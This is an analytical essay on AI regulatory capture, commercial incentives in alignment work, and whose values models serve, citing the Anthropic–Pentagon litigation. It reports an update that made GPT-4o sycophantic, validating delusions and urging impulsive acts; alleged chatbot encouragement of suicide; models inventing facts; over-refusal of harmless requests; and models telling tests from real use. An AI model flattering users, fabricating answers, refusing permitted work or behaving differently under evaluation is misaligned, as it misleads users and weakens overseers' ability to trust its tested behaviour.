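Wei and colleagues call some industry participation in regulation inevitable and desirable, because a government that knows little about the models will write rules that miss the danger or forbid harmless things. Listening to the firms is safer if the government also has experts who can tell when the firms are wrong.

### Alignment research as product development

Jessica Dai, a computer science researcher, argued in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) that commercial pressure turns alignment work into "product development in disguise". Dai was referring to reinforcement learning from human feedback and a variant in which an AI system, rather than people, compares the responses. Both methods make a chatbot more helpful, harmless and honest, qualities that customers also want. Dai called focus groups the original version of the technique.

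Dai's deeper objection was that the training taught chatbots to sound good without changing what they were capable of, even though fears of catastrophe were about dangerous capabilities. To illustrate this, Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. One invented "Mei Ling" and the other "Mei Chen", and both made her shy and studious. The developers had trained the models not to use slurs, but the models still produced the stereotype.

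Like Thompson, Dai believed that the people doing the work were sincere. Dai did not call on them to stop, but objected that a firm can take credit for protecting humanity when it is building something to sell. This complaint is close to the charge of safetywashing.

The complaint is only partly right, because safety work that pays for itself can still protect third parties. But a firm that would have done the work anyway has sacrificed nothing, so it is not owed a favourable law in return.

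### Rulers, professions and others who fear disruption

Rulers, like established firms, may block innovation to protect their position. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled this choice in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). Innovation makes a country richer and gives its rulers more to tax, but it can also make them easier to replace. In the model, rulers block innovation when they face enough political competition to feel threatened by it but still have the power to stop it. Rulers who face strong competition risk being replaced if they hold the economy back, and rulers who feel completely secure have no need to block innovation. A threat from abroad makes blocking less likely, because a backward country may lose a war. Acemoglu and Robinson used the model to explain why the elites of Russia and Austria-Hungary obstructed industrialisation in the nineteenth century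 while those of Britain and Germany allowed it.

The theory applies to the United States and China mainly through its exception. It predicts that both will push AI forward because each sees the other as a threat, which was Trump's reason for rejecting a slowdown. A government could still block uses of AI that endanger its own position. For example, it might promote AI in factories and the armed forces but require chatbots, in the name of safety, to avoid political subjects.

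Safety arguments can also protect professions. A doctor who says that an AI system should not diagnose patients without supervision may be protecting the patients, the profession's income or both. Yandle observed that industry and labour both want protection from technological change. Stigler found that larger occupations tended to win licensing laws earlier, though he admitted that the results were not robust. But a profession threatened by AI stands to lose income rather than political power, and it has to persuade a government to act for it. Acemoglu and Robinson have argued that people in this position are a weaker obstacle to new technology than rulers who fear losing power.

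AI firms are both disruptors and incumbents. A frontier developer gains when its models take over work from software companies or law firms, and loses when a cheaper model replaces its own. Self-interest would therefore lead it to support wide freedom to use AI in other industries but restrictions on who may build it. The pacing plan partly fits this prediction, since it would slow the development of new models without restricting the use of existing ones. But the developers would also have to accept the same limits as their rivals and let outsiders inspect their work, which fits the prediction less well.

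### What interviews and news reports show

The direct evidence suggests that AI companies spend more effort on weakening rules than on obtaining strict ones. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024, mostly with American experts from government, universities and think tanks. They interviewed no current employees of companies that develop general-purpose models. The experts most often named agenda-setting as a channel of influence (in 15 interviews), followed by lobbying and other advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9). The industry's prestige and its influence over the media each came up in 7.

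Most of the experts feared that this influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One of the two thought developers had no reason to build barriers around a business that did not yet make money. That reason is weaker now, since Silicon Continent reports that Anthropic told investors to expect $10.9 billion in revenue in one quarter of 2026. The interviews record what the experts believed rather than how often companies succeeded. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US policy.

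Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They had found 25 through their own reading and discussion, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits, the first of which coincided with the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Two people read each article and marked any of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, ranging from private meetings with officials to ignoring existing laws, and recorded 249 instances. In 49 articles they also found arguments that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or is needless red tape (15).

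These counts are a poor guide to how common capture is. Before discussing their answers, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and agreed on none in 35. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in 3 per cent of the Reuters reports, so the totals depend heavily on the choice of articles. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the extent of capture or show that any mechanism changed a rule, so their call to treat capture as an emergency goes further than their data. The arguments they found are more informative, because nearly all favour fewer or later rules.

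Both studies give reason to doubt that incumbents want strict safety laws. Wei and colleagues report that many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and that trade associations generally lobby against rules for general-purpose AI. A defender of the incumbency argument could reply that incumbents want a weak rule that binds everybody, as the former staffer suggested. That may be true, but if support for a rule and opposition to it both count as signs of capture, no evidence could refute the argument.

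People who oppose regulation have interests too. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". Wei and colleagues observe that some companies' accusations of regulatory capture appear to serve the companies making them. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) applied Yandle's theory to deregulation and concluded that alliances between moral advocates and those who stand to profit are universal, although the moral arguments that succeed vary with the administration. In AI, a developer that wants no rules can appeal to the need to beat China, just as one that wants its rivals restrained can appeal to the fear of catastrophe.

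### Telling a captured rule from a protective one

Scholars have not found an objective way to identify capture, according to *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, because the usual definitions depend on what counts as the public interest. In 1892 a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new railway regulator, because he expected it to come to share the railways' view. Historians have often quoted the letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reply that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. They make the same objection to economists who infer capture because a rule costs small firms more or because large firms have stopped complaining about it. Such evidence is a reason to suspect capture, but it is not enough to prove it.

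Under their own definition, quoted in The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016), regulation is captured when it moves repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An investigator therefore needs evidence about both a rule's effects and how it was made. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the law's stated purpose as a measure of the public interest, which would at least save investigators from having to devise their own.

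Other tests come from the ways a rule can help an incumbent. Stigler noted that if the oil quota had really been meant for national defence, a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply and sent the proceeds to the Treasury. It is a bad sign when legislators choose a rule that limits competition over one that would protect people equally well. It is also a bad sign when newcomers bear a burden that established firms with equally dangerous products escape. A rule meant to protect people should also make the leading firms do something they were not already doing, and the accord they signed at the White House in September was weak in this respect.

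The EU's AI Act is a suitable case because its drafting attracted heavy lobbying. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

| Test | Sign of capture | Result for these duties |
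|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The rule does little for people outside the industry | Passes: the duties address accidents, misuse and theft |
| Choice of rule | An equally safe rule would restrict competition less | Passes: developers need no licence, and the Act sets no limit on their number |
| Burden | Newcomers pay, whatever the danger | Mostly passes: the duties depend on the size of the training run |
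| Change | Leading firms can carry on as before | Mixed: the largest developers already did much of the testing |
| History | Industry moved the rule away from its purpose | Partly fails: industry pressed for weaker duties, with some success |

The evidence of capture is in the last row. An expert told Wei and colleagues that industry accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023. Other experts described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold so that it would cover fewer developers. Cédric O, a former French minister who had co-founded the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Birhane and colleagues cite an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which concluded that technology companies had reduced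 safety obligations and obtained exceptions for important products. Birhane and colleagues also report that the code of practice for general-purpose models became weaker with each draft, until its protections for human rights were optional.

Mistral was a challenger to the American leaders, and it wanted to escape the rules rather than impose them on others. If industry captured this law at all, it did so by making the law too lenient, which is the opposite of what Doctorow and the R Street Institute fear. This looks like what Moss and Carpenter call weak capture, which makes a rule less useful but still better than no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the rule. That judgement could change if the Act prevents few accidents or keeps many newcomers out of the market.

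The threshold may work less well over time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) criticises laws like this one for assuming that models improve mainly because developers use more computing power in the first, largest stage of training. Developers have found other ways to improve models, so a dangerous one could fall below the threshold. Computing power also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold will eventually apply to small developers whose models are no longer among the most capable. Raising it would then spare them a needless expense, even though large firms asked for the same change in 2023 for their own reasons.

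## How alignment protects users and third parties, and where it falls short

A safety measure that profits a company may still protect people who have little power to protect themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain cannot inspect the model, find out what its developer rewarded in training, or bargain for a more careful version. The developer has already made the training decisions for hundreds of millions of people. If better training makes a model less likely to encourage a delusion or invent a drug dose, users benefit whatever the developer's motive. Defenders of alignment can therefore accept that it sometimes helps incumbents and still think it worth having.

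This argument assumes that training choices cause or prevent such harms. The link is easiest to trace for flattery that confirms false beliefs, replies to people in crisis, and confident guessing.

### Flattery that users liked

In late April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most of them. The update made the model sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

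The cause was a change in what OpenAI rewarded. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response on several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe or liked by users, and trains the model to score higher overall. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Suppose a user describes a hopeless business plan. The existing signals give a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, but the thumbs give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the new signal has weight w and the existing ones share the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

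Candid reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

Flattering reply: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

Flattery scores higher once w is above 0.375. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI's explanation is similar. The company believes that the thumbs signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and sided with the users. The training had worked against OpenAI's clear intention. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's rules for its models had "an entire section" against sycophancy.

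OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery and to block a release over bad behaviour even when users like the model. This alignment work protects users from their own preference for flattery, which they express by clicking a button.

Competition would not have been enough to protect users. OpenAI responded within days when users complained loudly, but the flattery was extreme, and users in the trial had preferred that version. A mildly flattering version might have stayed in place and kept customers happy. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to echo users' opinions more, which suggests that the problem will not disappear as models improve.

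### Replies to people in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users cited in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users by September 2026, so the same share would now be more than 1.5 million. A change in ChatGPT's replies could affect that many people, though these figures don't show that it makes anyone suicidal, since people already in distress may turn to it.

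OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, checked them with outside clinicians and trained a new version of GPT-5 to follow them. Clinicians then compared the new model's replies with GPT-4o's, and an automated grader scored the new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Fall in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated score, previous GPT-5 → new GPT-5 |
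|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

For the test behind the 91 per cent figure, OpenAI chose conversations that its models were likely to handle badly, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9 per cent. ABC7 News nevertheless took the figure to mean that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9 per cent of the time. OpenAI estimated that replies that fell short of its guidelines became 65 to 80 per cent less common in actual use.

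OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and published the results itself. The standard is also uncertain, since clinicians judging whether a reply was acceptable agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

An outside test a year later was much less favourable. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a teen mode with stronger protections and alerts to parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, had tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts that summer and ran the same prompts again after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the new mode failed to refer teenagers to crisis help in more than one in four cases where it should have. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked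 to a parent's, but no parent's account received an alert. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations triggered alerts.

Some protections worked. NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reported that the chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play and that, according to the Institute's director, Tom Siegel, its answers in a crisis were generally shorter and had more substance. OpenAI objected that the testers hadn't waited the several hours it takes to link two accounts. Siegel replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. The delay may explain some of the missing alerts, but not the missed referrals, which don't depend on a parent's account. The testers also only posed as teenagers, so their results can't show how often real teenagers go without help.

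OpenAI published its own report on teenagers the same day. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and nearly half of those who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes. It is hard to attribute this to the reminder without knowing how many would have stopped anyway.

Several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT actively harmed users. In August 2025 a California family sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him to take his own life. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) describes the case of Austin Gordon, who died at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. By February 2026 a court had combined a number of such cases into a single California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more,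 according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement, and the families had not yet proved their claims at trial.

A chatbot may also fail a user by keeping what they say private. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, says ChatGPT also helped edit Sophie's suicide note. A system that alerted somebody might save a life, but people who knew about the alerts might stop confiding in it. According to Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*, Altman has said that experts are unsure how best to handle such crises. Reiley wants OpenAI, which currently holds the conversations of users who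 have died, to let researchers study them, which would help answer that question.

### Confident guessing

A model that doesn't know an answer can admit it or make up something plausible. Training can encourage either, depending on how the developer scores mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model that has a probability p of being right gains by guessing if

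p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k)

If wrong answers lose no points, guessing always improves the model's expected score, but if they lose 3 points, guessing helps only when the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

Testers can measure how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. This rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model gets right. Out of 100 questions, a model that knows 90 answers and guesses on 60 per cent of the rest gives 6 false answers, the same number as a model that knows only 40 and guesses on 10 per cent of the rest. Users of either model can't tell which answers are guesses.

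In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had used tests for invented facts mostly to track progress, not to block releases. It promised to treat invented facts as a reason to block a release, even when it could not measure the problem perfectly.

### Which harms competition punishes

If an AI writes code that calls a function that doesn't exist, the program crashes, and the business using it can switch to another AI company. Someone who asks about an obscure illness may never learn that the answer was a guess. AI companies therefore lose customers for guessing in some markets but not in others. Published comparisons help because they show buyers faults they couldn't have found themselves.

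Flattery is harder for competition to correct, because the person it harms may enjoy it. A developer that removes it may lose customers to one that doesn't. Users' emotional reliance could also look like success to a company that measures how often people come back.

An AI company's incentives are worst when the harm falls on someone other than the user. If a man wants a fake nude picture of a colleague, the company satisfies a customer by providing it, and the colleague, who has no account, can't respond by cancelling one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, finds ample documentation of people using AI for scams, blackmail and intimate images made without consent. But systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited, so a company that wanted to weigh them would struggle to quantify them. The report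 also describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks, and notes that most efforts to manage such risks are still voluntary.

One company's restraint may also achieve little by itself. Suppose a filter costs a developer $5 million a year to run and blocks images that would do $20 million of harm. If four in five of the blocked users make the same images with a rival's model, the filter prevents only $4 million of harm, less than its cost. If every developer adds a filter, each one prevents close to $20 million of harm. A developer acting alone has no commercial reason to add the filter and only a weak public-spirited reason, even though everyone would gain if all developers added one. Open-weight models limit even what joint action can achieve, because users can remove a filter from a model that runs on their own computers.

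But firms also protect third parties, and sometimes neglect their own users. When OpenAI released the flattering update, the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users, and none tested for flattery. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The victims would mostly be third parties.

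A likely explanation is that a disaster would disgrace the company responsible and invite regulation of the whole industry. A fake picture of one private person usually does neither. Companies therefore have much more reason to prevent the gravest harms to third parties than the smaller ones that happen every day.

### What companies choose to study

If alignment mainly protected the public, one might expect companies to study how their models affect people after release. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for such work in 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by subject.

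They found that the companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, most of it done before release, while their attention to bias had declined. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with high-risk uses and behaviours, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "sycophancy". Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers contained any of them. They found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

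The totals hide a difference between subjects. Dividing the counts for each subject by the number of papers from each group gives these rates:

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Medical uses | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |

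Relative to their output, companies published about twice as much as universities on inaccuracy, the fault paying customers are most likely to notice. They published about a third as much on misinformation and fraud, which mostly hurt other people. The counts are small (24 company papers on accuracy and 8 on misinformation), but they fit companies' incentive to focus on problems their customers notice.

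The evidence that companies moved research away from deployed systems is weaker. Strauss and colleagues say that research on risks after release had consistently been a low priority for companies, so there was little to move away from. Their division of work into before and after release also doesn't separate work that protects people from work that doesn't. The change that made GPT-4o flatter its users and the changes that improved its successor's replies to people in crisis were all made in training, which they count as work before release.

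The word search's behavioural terms also left out suicide, self-harm and emotional reliance, and the data ended a month before the GPT-4o update, so the study cannot show how companies responded to the events of 2025. The study excluded the safety reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models.

A count of papers measures what companies share, which may be much less than what they know. Companies have records of what users ask and how models reply, and Strauss and colleagues argue that they have reason to keep those records private because they fear lawsuits and competitors. A company can use its records to protect its own customers, but other developers' customers don't benefit, which makes that knowledge a club good in economic terms. Having the records also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them in time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest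 Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial pressure and on a philosophy that prioritizes unlikely catastrophes. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) offers evidence against the second explanation. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with human extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk. But the review covered the whole field, whereas Strauss and colleagues were describing a few companies, which publish much of their work outside journals. A method tested only in a laboratory may also fail in real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which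 makes it more important to monitor them after release.

### Protecting people from what they want

Some people object that much of this protection is paternalistic because a company overrides adults' choices for their own good. An adult may want frank information about drugs, a violent story or a companion who always agrees. The objection applies to protections involving flattery, emotional reliance and conversations about self-harm, where the user is the potential victim, but not to a refusal to make a fake nude of somebody else, which protects another person.

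Mistakes make the objection stronger. Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, so protecting other people may leave a nurse without an answer to a question about overdoses. Rare dangers are especially hard to detect without false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of users with signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of users show such signs, or 150 in every 100,000. The detector would flag about 143 of them, along with nearly 1,000 others, so seven out of eight people flagged would not be in danger.

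The harm from flagging people who don't need help depends on how the company responds. Showing a helpline number to 1,000 such people does little damage, but ending their conversations or contacting their families would be a serious intrusion. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a less intrusive alert, in which an adult chooses a trusted contact beforehand for the company to notify.

John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalism, replied to part of the objection in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound usually wants to know, so flattery works against what they want. A model that admits it doesn't know an answer restricts nobody and gives the user a reason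 to check before acting.

Mill's reply does not cover a person who understands the risk and accepts it. He thought passers-by should warn the man if the bridge was merely dangerous, then let him decide. By that standard, an adult who knowingly chooses a flattering companion should be warned but allowed to have one. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* conceded that a single default could not suit 500 million people. A person in a suicidal crisis is a harder case, because the crisis may impair the judgement that Mill wanted to respect.

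Mill excluded children from his harm principle, and few people object to protecting them, but people disagree about how. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants teenagers to stay off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares this to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until 18, and says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping teenagers on ChatGPT, though the benefits to them may be real.

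Protecting teenagers without restricting adults requires knowing which users are teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically places people in teen mode if its system estimates they are under 18. In the Institute's tests, accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version for days, even after the testers said they were 13. OpenAI could have the system classify users as under 18 on less evidence, but this would restrict more adults by mistake.

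## Whose values an AI system is aligned with

When ChatGPT places a teenager in teen mode, it gives answers that OpenAI, and perhaps a parent, think suitable, though the teenager may have wanted different ones. A system can be aligned with its user, its developer, the state or the people affected by what it does, so calling it "aligned" is incomplete without specifying which. These parties often agree. For example, none of them gains when a model invents a drug dose. Where they disagree, better training cannot settle whose values the system should follow.

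### One request and the people who disagree about it

Suppose a journalist uploads photographs of police officers beating protesters and asks an AI model to find the officers' names from public social media profiles.

| Party | Preferred response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist (user) | The names | To publish them |
| Developer | A polite refusal | To avoid lawsuits and a ban in that country |
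| State | A refusal, and a report of who asked | To protect the police and find the journalist |
| Officers (affected) | A refusal | To avoid harassment at home |
| Protesters (affected) | The names | To take the officers to court |

If the developer trains the model never to identify strangers from photographs, the officers benefit, while the journalist and the protesters lose. The same training protects a woman whom a stalker photographed on a train. If the developer instead trains the model to do whatever its user asks, the journalist can identify the officers, but the stalker can also identify the woman. Someone loses under either kind of training, and the better the training works, the more certain that loss becomes.

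In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, divided alignment into a technical part, how to make a system reliably follow given values, and a normative part, which values to give it. He doubted that researchers could solve the technical part first and load the values later, as some hope to do. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a score, which suits a morality based on maximising happiness better than one based on rights that nobody may trade away. Developers now also train models on written principles, which can include rights, so this obstacle looks smaller than it did in 2020, but somebody still has to choose the principles.

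### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most public dispute over that choice began with a military contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could select and attack targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two.

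According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Amodei objected to using Claude for autonomous warfare because it was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. He objected to its use for surveillance on the grounds that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Better engineering could remove the first objection, but it would make the second more pressing because a more capable model would be better at surveillance.

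Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold "veto power" over it. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds. Or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within days, the department formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

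The department has a serious case. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of critical military AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president, and courts can stop an unlawful operation, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's executives for a bad judgement about warfare. Anthropic answered that it was declining to sell a product for two purposes, not making military decisions, and that it had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

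### Two rulings on the same training

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in the California court, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in that case covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system, and Lin found no sound basis for thinking that Anthropic would do so. The company cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the department tests each new model before use. The day after the designation, the official who had described Anthropic as hostile emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

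On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute in this case defines the risk more broadly, to include "any person" who might manipulate a system to disrupt its use. The court reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the department could not be sure Claude would perform as needed. The majority also held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

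Judge Lin listed Anthropic's alignment methods among Claude's "layers of protection" against unreliable behaviour, while the Washington majority counted the same training as restrictions that could make a military tool fail. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a refusal that protects a third party is a fault to a buyer who wants the task done. The trained restrictions are separate from the two limits in the contract, which Lin found Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The government's brief to Lin relied on the experience of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and had some requests refused until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

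If the Washington ruling stands, a developer that trains its own principles into a model may lose government business for doing so, even when its contract forbids very little. That would add to the alignment tax on any refusal the government dislikes. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the September ruling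 stood.

### Government rules on what models may say

Governments also write rules about the values in a model's answers. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023, and in July 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **What the rules cover** | Language models that federal agencies buy | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China |
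| **Required values** | "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" | "Core socialist values", with no content that incites subversion or harms the country's image |
| **Main sanction** | Loss of the contract | Suspension of the service |
| **What stays outside** | Models sold to anyone else | Models that the public cannot use |

China's requirements are also more exact. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones. The second limit stops a developer from complying by making the model refuse to discuss politics at all.

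The American order allows a developer to build in partisan judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them. This rule is useful because it lets users find out whose values they are getting. But "neutrality" also has to be defined, and the officials who buy the model decide which views count as ideological. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideology to keep out.

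The biggest difference is that an American developer can ignore the order and sell to everyone else, while a Chinese developer that ignores the rules cannot serve the Chinese public. Hegseth's ban on contractors would have narrowed that difference, because a company that refused the Pentagon would also have lost much of its private business. Lin found no legal authority for the ban.

A model used abroad can still reflect the values of the government where it was made, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model is free to change those values. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 so that it would answer questions the Chinese government censors. Two countries that disagree about what a chatbot should say can therefore use different versions of the same model.

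### Principles for people who disagree

Gabriel argued that developers should choose values by looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, which does not require first settling which morality is true. He discussed several ways to find such principles.

The American philosopher John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles for different reasons. A Catholic might support religious freedom because God wants faith to be sincere, and an atheist might support it because no state should enforce a falsehood. Jacques Maritain, a French philosopher involved in the discussions behind the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, recalled participants saying they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why". Gabriel thought human rights were a promising basis for such a consensus on AI.

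Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, which each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. Two states that agree to limit AI because neither can get ahead of the other have a truce, and it may end when one of them does. Rawls thought a truce could deepen into a consensus as people grew up with its benefits. Europe's religious truces took generations to become a consensus, and AI developers may not have that long.

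Another of Gabriel's methods is to work out which principles people would choose without knowing their own position, behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance. In the police case, people would not know whether they would be the journalist, an officer, a protester or the woman on the train. They might choose to let a model identify only officials accused of abusing their power on duty. This rule is more selective than obeying every user or refusing every request. A third method is to combine people's actual preferences, for example by voting.

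Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed the argument in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They criticise two popular answers, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be "helpful, honest and harmless". They say neither gives enough guidance when several parties are involved or justifies the system's behaviour to the people it affects. On their view, alignment means treating those people's claims fairly, under principles that come from a fair process and can vary with the context. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* adds that fairness means respecting each claim in proportion to its strength. The woman on the train has a much stronger claim to stay anonymous than the stalker has to learn her name.

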